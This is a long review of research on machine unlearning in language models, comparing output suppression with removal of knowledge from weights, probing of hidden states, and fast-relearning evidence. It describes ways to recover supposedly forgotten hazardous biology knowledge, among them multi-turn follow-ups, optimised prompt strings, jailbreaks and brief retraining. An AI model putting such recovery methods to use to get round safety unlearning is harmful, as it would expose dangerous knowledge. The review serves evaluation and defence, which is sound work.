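A model that seems to have forgotten something when asked single questions may still answer correctly after ordinary follow-ups. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to make Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B forget hazardous biology, and then asked the WMDP questions with follow-ups. After NPO, 24.9% of Llama's first answers were right, which looks like guessing. When Pan and Wang pointed out its wrong answers and asked again, its score rose to 69.7%. Guessing again with one wrong option ruled out would account for a rise to about 50%. Asking the model to reconsider without hinting whether it had been right gave stronger evidence, because Llama's score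 rose to 47.8%, while a guesser's would stay at 25%. Zephyr's score hardly changed after the same treatment.

Earlier conversation alone had a smaller effect. One NPO version of Llama rose from 25.8% to 33.4% after a few multiple-choice questions about sociology.

RMU held up better. Llama's score rose only from 26.9% to 31.9% after correction, partly because it changed just 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than erasure. However, when they barred the model from repeating a wrong answer, it chose correctly among the other three options 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so this kind of questioning had little knowledge to bring out. RMU had a different drawback. Once a conversation included WMDP questions, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 23%.

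Careful versions of gradient ascent and NPO would probably do better than the ones in these experiments. Both methods had already lowered Llama's general knowledge score from 57% to between 25% and 30%. In the second round, the models may therefore have regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions as much as any knowledge of biology. The study also covers only two fairly small models. Still, a test that stopped after one question would have passed models that gave many of the right answers on the next turn.

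A defender of output control can respond by calibrating on whole conversations instead of single questions. That should help with ordinary users, as long as the sample includes conversations in which they argue back.

### Removal and suppression in law and policy

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. Suppression leaves the training data's influence in the weights, and a model can still produce something similar to the data after removal. Neither method controls what people do with an output.

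In US copyright law, whether an output infringes often depends on whether it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which no program can decide reliably. A filter strict enough to stop every infringing image of Spiderman would probably also block parodies, which the law may permit, and other heroes in red and blue. Removing the protected pictures from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse because its training data included photographs people had taken of him, for instance at Disney World.

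Suppressing a model's output satisfies some privacy requests but not others. It doesn't address a complaint that a company trained on someone's data without consent. But removing a person's data may not keep their health status private, because a model can correctly infer it by combining what it learned from similar people with details in a user's prompt. European law has accepted suppression for some purposes. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results, and Bogen and colleagues describe the outcome as a duty to hide the information from searches in the EU, without necessarily deleting it from storage.

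It is hard even to specify which dangerous knowledge to remove. A student could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and few people would want a model that knew no chemistry. Users can also supply the missing information in the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

Another drawback of a filter is that it may need to keep the information it blocks. To block pictures of Spiderman, a system needs some part that can recognise him. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could find and remove copies of them. Marlowe might reasonably dislike a filter that has to store her birthplace on a list in order to block it.

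Developers also can't enforce filters once they release the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. That person can also train the model further, which may bring back knowledge that the developer had only suppressed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that their method offers no protection against somebody with direct access to the model.

### Sorting methods by what they intend

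The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. The removal group includes gradient ascent, NPO and the subtraction of weight vectors. The suppression group includes RMU, training on refusals or wrong answers, and methods that alter the prompt or the token probabilities.

Sorting methods by aim helps readers work out what a developer is promising, but it doesn't show what the method did. Yoon and colleagues, who also sort by aim, put gradient ascent and NPO under suppression. Ren and colleagues themselves conclude that the gradient-ascent family mostly suppresses in practice. In work they review, some models that failed on a full question answered part of it correctly, and one attack recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the prompts.

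They think such models treat forgotten material as a signal to act ignorant. If a tester asks about a forgotten author and a retained author together, the model may fail both questions. A model that had never been trained on material about the forgotten author should still be able to answer the question about the retained one.

### Where output control is enough

Several of the critics accept output control for many purposes. Bogen and colleagues write that suppression often seems to be what interested parties "really care about", and suggest that courts and regulators might ask for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for commercial products if the model doesn't reproduce the material under expected use, though they want research on true removal to continue.

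Controlling the outputs is most clearly enough when a company runs the model on its own servers, the harm comes from what users read, and an occasional leak is tolerable. Examples include a chatbot that should stop reciting song lyrics and one that should stop telling strangers where a private person was born. The company can watch for new ways around its filter and update it.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. That is harder to accept, because a single successful attempt to get around the suppression could do great harm.

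Output control can't satisfy a law that forbids the use of the data itself. Alkhatib and colleagues concede this, but reply that privacy law is only one reason for unlearning. They also want separate research on stopping attackers from reconstructing training data from the weights, and call the two lines of work "necessary and complementary". So if Marlowe only wants the company's chatbot not to mention Ghent, the third developer, whose model declines to discuss private individuals, may have done enough for her, at least until the company publishes the weights.

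## The view that the knowledge must be gone from inside the model

Anyone who downloads a published model gets everything its weights still hold. The mechanistic criterion is aimed at this situation and is stricter than output control because it requires erasure. Under it, a model has forgotten a fact only when no weight or internal state carries that fact, whatever the model outputs.

The best argument for the criterion is that a developer can stop a model from giving an answer by changing only its last step. A language model computes a hidden state, the set of activations at one layer, and its last step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. Suppose this final state consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 when the answer is "Ghent" and 0 otherwise. If the developer sets the weights applied to the second number to zero, that number no longer affects the output, but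 anyone who inspects the hidden state can still read it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version. They call a direction in the hidden state $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes every token's score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Equal changes cancel when the model converts scores into probabilities, so the output hardly moves. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the prompt, $R$ the hidden state and $Z$ the output token. With some assumptions about noise,

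$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The average position along the insensitive direction for each answer is $\mu_S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely those positions spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, but the hidden state can still contain a great deal because the second bound doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

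However, the first bound holds the prompt fixed and the second doesn't. Suppose a model was never trained on text about any of twenty potters. Its hidden state after "The birthplace of Edda Marlowe is" still differs from its state after the same words about another potter, because the names differ. Somebody who already knew all twenty birthplaces could match each state to the right city, so the mutual information would be high even though the model contains none of the birthplaces. The theorem therefore shows that a model that doesn't output the answer may still contain it, but not that information in a hidden state came from training on the fact.

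Experiments on image classifiers show the same gap between outputs and hidden states. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found that adjusting only the final classifier could make accuracy on the forget set negligible while preserving accuracy on the retained data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for removing one class from a network that sorts small pictures into ten. After amnesiac unlearning, the network's accuracy on that class was 0%, but a simple classifier trained on its activations identified the class 75% of the time. After another method, SSD, the figures were 0% and 70%.

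### What researchers can measure

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts whose labels are known and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe beats chance on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the label, though the model may never use that information.

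A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a different kind of probe might still find it. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and the answer is "Ghent" when their signs match. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the two, can't separate the matching cases from the others, but a probe that multiplies them is right every time.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, use three other measures, which show how much a model has changed inside without picking out a particular fact. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other:

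$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

$K_X$ and $K_Y$ are tables of the similarities between texts in the two models, after centring. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If a layer had a single activation, CKA would be the squared correlation between that activation's values in the two models. If the models were identical, reversing the activation's sign on every text in one of them would leave the score at 1, although the next layer would receive the opposite signal. A change to one fact may also barely affect a score calculated over hundreds of texts.

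Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Xu and colleagues check whether the first direction has turned, and how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's first two directions. Averaged over all $L$ layers, the second measure gives the mean PCA distance:

$$\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{(\Delta_{i,1})^2+(\Delta_{i,2})^2}$$

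where $\Delta_{i,1}$ and $\Delta_{i,2}$ are the movements along the two directions in layer $i$. The plane leaves out most of what a layer represents, so a fact could survive a large movement or disappear without any.

The diagonal of the Fisher information matrix estimates how strongly the predictions depend on each weight $w_i$:

$$F_{ii}\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

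Xu and colleagues found that these Fisher values fall sharply after heavy unlearning. But a low value doesn't show on its own that a fact has gone, because the value can also be low when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. If a single score decides between Ghent and Bruges, the derivative of Ghent's log-probability with respect to that score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of Ghent. The square of this derivative is 0.25 when the two cities are equally likely and 0.0001 when Ghent's probability is 99%.

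### Traces in the weights

*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to check the weights themselves. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the text. Comparing one of these vectors with the model's vocabulary shows which tokens it makes more likely. In a chat version of Llama 2 7B, one vector in layer 20 makes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" more likely. Hong and colleagues call it a concept vector for Harry Potter.

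Their two models, Llama and OLMo, each had 352,256 candidate vectors. They discarded 30% in each layer using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a concept, and reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to one vector at a time, and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

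The published version, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), reports that standard unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. After gradient ascent, Llama's answers about the target concepts were very different from its original answers (ROUGE-L 0.35), but the concept vectors were almost identical to the originals (cosine similarity 0.999). When hostile prompts brought the knowledge back, they did so by raising the vectors' coefficients. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the knowledge and such prompts worked less often.

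The similarity of 0.999 is weak evidence on its own, because a small change in weights can have a large effect. The results from the hostile prompts are more convincing, because those prompts brought the same vectors back into use. However, Hong and colleagues chose concepts with a vector that was easy to find, and an obscure potter's birthplace may not have one. They describe changing these vectors as only a minimum requirement for unlearning.

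### Reading out the answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues use probes that write text. For each layer, they take a copy of the model's last step, train it on 80% of the forget-set questions to produce the right answers from that layer's hidden states, and test it on the other 20%. One question about a news story was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004. The probe on layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005.

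The probes found more knowledge than the outputs revealed for most methods on TOFU, and for all the methods on the MUSE news articles. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, RMU scored 31.2%, lower than NPO (42.5%) and its simplified variant SimNPO (41.6%). Li and colleagues had also found little with linear probes. But when the new probes could write free answers, they extracted more hazardous knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two.

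Some of this knowledge may come from the probes' training rather than from the model. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a probe trained on most of them might predict some of the remaining answers even if the model doesn't contain them. Running the same probes on a retrained model would measure this effect, but Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original.

They also propose a method, PARS, that repeatedly trains probes on the hidden states and then changes the model to make the probes fail. On the news articles, it resisted relearning better than the other methods, with a verbatim score of 26.8 after relearning, compared with 39.5 for the next best. On TOFU, it scored the same as NPO after relearning. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question, they measured leakage of 73.7 for the PARS model and 84.3 for the original model, so making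 the probes fail had not stopped the model from leaking the information in its outputs.

PARS may also make the withdrawn authors stand out. Its membership inference score was −104.6, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but a retrained model would be unlikely to score near −100. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning generally leaves detectable "fingerprints" in a model's behaviour and hidden states.

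### How many bits are left

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to measure how much information unlearning removed and how much it left. Their probes predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, a yes-or-no label $Y$ that can carry at most one bit. If $B$ stands for the original model's activations and $U$ for the unlearned model's, then

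$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unique to }B}+I_{\text{shared by }B\text{ and }U}$$

They call the first part unlearned knowledge and the second residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model's last hidden layer, push the two probes to make the same predictions, and measure how well the probes do. The estimate is meant as a lower bound because a better probe might find more.

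For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained model. The gradient ascent model would still have passed the behavioural test, because its forget quality was 0.55, far above TOFU's usual threshold of 0.05. Residual knowledge also helped predict which models an attacker could restore to their old behaviour by further training. Across three model families, its correlation with the attack's success was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score.

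These figures are imprecise, and at least one of the estimates for Llama must be far off. The equation above implies that unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to what the original model's activations reveal, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. The Llama total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU.

The label is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a fact removed. A hidden state might show that a question concerns a withdrawn author without containing the answer, and the reverse is also possible. This may partly explain why RMU does best in this audit and badly in the one by Reisizadeh and colleagues, although the two audits also used different models and data. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested membership and suggest that future work look at specific sensitive attributes.

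### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues combined internal measures with relearning. They mainly used the open models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and repeated parts of the work on five others with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to make Yi-6B forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen forget worked mathematics problems. The six main methods were gradient ascent, NPO, versions of each that also penalise changes in predictions on retained text (the KL versions), gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on random labels. They later added RMU and three newer methods.

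After unlearning, they briefly trained each model on the forget set itself, retained text from the same field, or unrelated text, using no more text than the forget set contains. They call forgetting reversible if this relearning brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruined accuracy on the retain set. The two distinctions give four regimes, which these results from Yi-6B illustrate. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

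| Regime | Method | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with KL, one request | 66–71% | 53–59% | about 77% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
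| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with WAGLE, 50 requests | 37.8% | 55.9% | 46.9% |

Small steps here means a step size of $5\times10^{-6}$, and large steps means $3\times10^{-5}$. The ranges in the first row cover four step sizes.

After a single request, CKA and the direction of the first principal component had hardly changed, which fits the quick return of accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can greatly alter the probabilities while leaving the earlier layers' features intact. Larger changes across many layers compound and can destroy the features.

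The internal measures were most useful after 100 unlearning requests. Gradient ascent left Yi-6B almost unable to predict the forget set with either small or large steps, so accuracy alone gave little indication of which model would recover after relearning. The mean PCA distance was 11.5 after small steps and 133 after large ones. Relearning reduced it to 1.4 in the small-step model, but only to 105 in the large-step model.

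In another reversible case, accuracy had fallen to 0%. Giving the model five worked examples, paraphrasing the questions, using a known jailbreak and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to raise it above 0.03%, but relearning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. A developer who tried only the other attacks would have concluded that the text was gone, although the model was by then also useless for most other purposes.

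Xu and colleagues give no numerical boundaries between the regimes, and some of their labels are more favourable than the results justify. Even after one request, plain gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's score on the retain set by 11 to 16 points. They give NPO after six requests with large steps as an example of reversible forgetting, though accuracy on the forget set was 71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after it.

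The mean PCA distance is also of little use for comparing models. Gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B by 25.9, but the model still predicted the forget set with 75.2% accuracy. It moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 1.8, and that model's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, and Xu and colleagues didn't find it in their main experiments. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the accuracy. They then tried WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, together with gradient ascent and training on retained text. Relearning on half the retain set raised accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. In a second run with larger steps, relearning on unrelated text raised it only from 27.8% to 31.5%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

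Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is an important qualifier because they did not retrain these models on any of the forget set. An attacker who had a few of those texts might recover much more of the knowledge. Unlearning also lowered Yi-6B's performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 points.

Unrelated text did raise accuracy on the forget set in a model unlearned with plain gradient ascent, from 0% to 65.7%. That model had changed more internally than the second WAGLE model, with a mean PCA distance of 31.7 compared with 26.0, yet it recovered far more accuracy. The amount of internal change is therefore not enough to tell whether forgetting will last, at least when comparing different methods.

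Some of that 65.7% may be general ability to predict text, which the model had also lost. Xu and colleagues compare everything with the original model and give no figure for a model never trained on the forget set. The next section covers how far relearning shows that knowledge was still there.

### Matching scores, different activations

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained reference models without the forget set. Their models answer multiple-choice questions about images. For each test, they trained an original model on 1,000 questions and a reference model on 900 of them, leaving out the 100 that unlearning had to remove from the original. They trained both by adjusting only small sets of weights added to an existing model. Six unlearning methods, each with three step sizes, produced 234 unlearned models, of which 170 still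 answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly.

The distance in behaviour between two models was the gap in their accuracy on forgotten questions plus the gap on retained ones. In one test, the original model scored 0.99 on forgotten questions and 0.95 on retained ones, while the retrained model scored 0.81 and 0.96, so the distance between them was 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. An unlearned model that scored 0.85 and 0.95 would be 0.05 from the retrained model. Of the 170 usable models, 132 were closer to the retrained model than the original was.

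Khan and colleagues compared the models internally by taking the activations at the second-to-last layer for each forgotten question and averaging their distance from the retrained model's. By this measure, 159 of the 170 models were farther from the retrained model than the original was. The other 11 were closer, but none by more than 2.2%. Depending on the test, the median model was 13% to 31% farther away than the original.

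This shows that the methods reached similar scores without moving towards the retrained model's activations, though they did not necessarily move in the opposite direction. If two points are 10 units apart and one moves 5 units at right angles to the line between them, the distance grows to about 11.2, an increase of 12%. Almost any sizeable change in an unrelated direction would also increase the distance, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that activation distance grows with the size of the update.

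Khan and colleagues trained one original and one retrained model per test, both with the same random seed, which may have kept their activations unusually close. A second model retrained with a different seed would have been a useful comparison, since it might be farther from the first retrained model than the original is. Without it, the distance can't show whether the unlearned models still held anything they should have lost.

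Khan and colleagues found hidden knowledge with a behavioural test. They trained models on each question with its answer options in several orders, so that the models had to learn the content of the answers. On one set of science questions, when the unlearned models got a forgotten question wrong in the original order, they answered it correctly in all the other orders tried 25% of the time. The retrained model did so 6% of the time. On the other set, the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge.

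### Where the two kinds of test agree

| Case | Behaviour | Inside the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, one request, gradient ascent (Xu and colleagues) | Forget-set accuracy falls from 79% to 58–65% | CKA stays near 1 | No |
| Yi-6B, 100 requests, large steps (Xu and colleagues) | Forget-set accuracy is 0% | Mean PCA distance is 133 | Yes, but the model is ruined |
| Llama 2 7B, the stag party (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | Answers 2004 | Probe gives the correct year, 2005 | No |
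| Image classifier, amnesiac unlearning (*Erased, but Not Gone*) | 0% on the forgotten class | Probe is right 75% of the time | No |
| 170 image-question models (Khan and colleagues) | 132 move closer to retrained scores | 159 move away from retrained activations | Mostly no |
| Llama retrained without some TOFU authors (Goel and colleagues) | Matches retraining by definition | 0.002 bits remain | Yes |

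Of these six cases, only the retrained model passes both kinds of test and remains usable.

### How much may remain

If the mechanistic criterion is taken literally, a model that never trained on the forget set can fail it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe identified the forgotten class 46% of the time after a method called SCRUB was applied, close to the result for a retrained network and above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A network that has never trained on pictures of cats can still have features for fur and ears from pictures of dogs, and a probe trained on labelled cats can combine them. Likewise, the retrained models in the study by Khan and colleagues answered between 77% and 85% of the forgotten questions correctly, partly because they could infer some answers from retained data.

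A more reasonable criterion for a request to delete data is that the fact should be no easier to read from the unlearned model than from a retrained one. This fits the view of Yoon and colleagues, who cite the audit by Goel and colleagues as evidence that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information. Like retrain equivalence, the criterion is too lenient for dangerous knowledge.

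The other difficulty is that nobody can try every probe. A model treated with RMU passed linear probes but failed probes that generate text, and a model that passes both might fail a third kind. Davis gave up on the strong form of forgetting in people for a similar reason. Researchers can at least test whether a model uses the information they find. Hong and colleagues did this by damaging the concept vectors that seemed to carry the information and checking whether the model's answers changed.

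To check whether an unlearned model still contains Marlowe's birthplace, a developer could train identical probes on that model and a retrained one, using the birthplaces of other potters, and then apply both probes to her name. If the probe on the unlearned model produced "Ghent" clearly more often, over several retrained models and random seeds, that would be good evidence that the model still contained the fact. Otherwise, the developer could say only that these probes had found nothing extra in the unlearned model.

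## Whether fast relearning shows that the knowledge was still there

An unlearned model may give a forgotten fact again after very little further training. Many researchers conclude that the fact never left the weights. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. An unlearned model and a control model, which never trained on the fact, receive identical further training.
2. The unlearned model regains the fact sooner than the control learns it.
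3. Further training starts from the weights and nothing else, so something in the unlearned model's weights gave it a head start.
4. The two models' histories differ only in whether they once included the fact.
5. The unlearned model therefore kept something from having learned the fact.

The conclusion is only that the model kept something, which could be the fact, familiarity with the names involved, or a general skill. The fourth premise is also hard to satisfy exactly, because the control model has not gone through unlearning.

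### Why the control matters

Ebbinghaus's measure of savings carries over directly:

$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps each model needs to reach the same score. Suppose an unlearned model names Ghent as Edda Marlowe's birthplace again after 50 steps. If the control needs 200 steps, the saving is 75%. If the control also needs 50, the saving is zero, and the fast relearning is no evidence that the unlearned model kept anything. If the control needs only 40, the saving is −25%, so unlearning has made this fact harder to learn than a new one.

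Models can learn some new facts in far fewer than fifty steps. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, found that a small language model typically needed about four steps to learn an invented fact it had never seen. Without a control, someone who saw an unlearned model regain such a fact in four steps could easily conclude that it had never forgotten it.

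In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the control's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost the same, so on these texts it had retrain equivalence. But when they trained both models on Korean, the first one learned it much faster. They got the same result with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

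A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean at about the control's pace. The first model's head start must therefore have come from the weights it brought from its original training, not from copying the control.

This result is evidence against expecting retrain equivalence to protect a model against further training. It is less informative about facts, because Korean includes an alphabet, a vocabulary and a grammar, and the experiment doesn't show which of these the model had kept.

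### Training on some facts and testing others

If the further training includes the forgotten fact, the model can learn the answer from that training, so only the speed of relearning can suggest that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided supplying the answer. They divided a set of forgotten facts at random, trained the unlearned model on one part and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

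Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as in the previous section. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Had it been 1949, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

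Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. Three of their four datasets covered facts from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity with near-duplicates removed. The fourth contained the birth years of invented people, which they added by fine-tuning, a short later stage of training. They trained on 628 questions and tested on another 157.

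The study compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

For the pretrained facts, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same further training. Guessing among four options adds to both scores, so this figure overstates how much of the knowledge was still there. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a model that had lost everything would still score 25%, or 33% of the original's score. An unlearned model at 88% of the original's score would get 66%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from each score leaves 41 out of 50, or 82%. The result is still damaging to all three methods after this correction.

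When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the model still recovered the forgotten years. The need to preserve other abilities therefore did not explain the methods' limited success.

Researchers also checked that the relearning test could detect facts they had hidden on purpose. They put invented birth years into the first half of a model's layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although the first half had not changed. Training on some of the birth years quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

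### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

In the main experiment, however, further training restored the invented birth years after RMU, but after the other two methods accuracy stayed below 35% of the original model's. A model that had never trained on any of the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same further training. If the original model scored close to 100%, the other two methods had removed nearly all knowledge of the birth years.

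Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This is plausible because a fact may appear in many wordings over a long period of pretraining, while other learning builds on the same weights. The model learned the birth years last, in a short stage, so gradient ascent may have roughly reversed those training steps. RMU scrambles activations instead, which could explain why the birth years survived it.

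But this result came from a single dataset and was sensitive to small changes in it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and the forgotten birth years did return. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the forgotten birth years no longer returned.

In later work, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*) brought back both fine-tuned and pretrained facts, which doesn't support a simple rule that only fine-tuned facts can be erased. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how forgotten answers return. Training on related text also makes those answers more likely if the text and the answers affect the weights in similar ways. The account covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, because its equations don't describe pretraining.

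The TOFU benchmark uses fine-tuning to teach a model facts about invented authors, so a method that does well on it may do worse on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts.

### Sentence form and topic

Training a model on harmless text can restore forgotten facts that the text doesn't contain. Earlier work mostly attributed this to the text and the facts sharing a topic, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that similar sentence structure mattered more.

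In one experiment, researchers made a version of Llama 2 7B forget ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then tested whether it could name the author born in a certain city on a certain date. Before the test, they trained the model on one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same authors, such as the city where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions that asked for names in the same way as the test, but about different authors.

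They measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. Turning "born in Ghent" into "born in Genoa" takes three edits in 13 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.77. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

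In one comparison, further training on questions about the same authors restored none of their names, even though the questions contained them. Further training on questions in the same form restored 80% of the names within 23 steps. Neither set of questions restored any names in a model retrained without data on the ten authors, so the further training had not supplied the recovered names.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that relearning depended on the topic of the training text. The texts differed in length, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When the models trained for the same number of steps, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even training on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as training on passages about Harry.

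The structure of TOFU's answers helps to explain these results. A typical answer opens with "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name. Unlearning had lowered the probability of the opening more than that of the name. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the opening, and training on other authors' names restored it, so the model gave the forgotten names again. The completion test is better evidence than fast relearning that the knowledge was still there, because it involves no further training.

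If the fixed wording was the problem, varying it should help. The researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, and after enough unlearning steps, neither the supplied opening nor training on similar questions brought the names back. By contrast, models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" regained nearly all the names within a few steps. The same could happen to the third developer's model in the Marlowe example, which declines to discuss private individuals.

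Knowledge of Harry Potter from pretraining followed a similar pattern. Questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the answers better than passages about Harry did, even though those passages fully or partly revealed half of the answers. The test had only ten questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, so better fluency may have raised some scores.

Similar sentence form isn't always enough to bring unlearned facts back. The birth years that Deeb and Roger invented all took the same form, yet two methods seem to have removed them. Unlearning several wordings of each fact may have helped, but Deeb and Roger did the same with the pretrained facts, and those came back.

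### A shared barrier

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that Deeb and Roger got their results because unlearning adds a single "inhibitor" that blocks all the forgotten material, and training on any part of that material removes the inhibitor.

The effect also appeared in two toy tasks. In one, a classifier of points on a plane was made to forget two groups of points, A and B. Its accuracy on A fell from 100% to 2%, and training on B alone raised it to 93%. In the other, a tiny transformer predicted sequences of three symbols, and training on B brought back 73% of its performance on A. Some of this recovery may be ordinary generalisation from B to A, since performance on A recovered more when the groups of points overlapped.

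If relearning spreads because the forgotten material shares one inhibitor, separate inhibitors should stop the spread. Layered unlearning tries to create them by making the model forget group A while keeping group B, and then making it forget both. Training on B should then remove the inhibitor that covers both groups but leave the earlier one on A. In the plane task, training on B brought accuracy on A back to only 30%, but training on A brought accuracy on B back to 96%, so the method limited the spread in only one direction.

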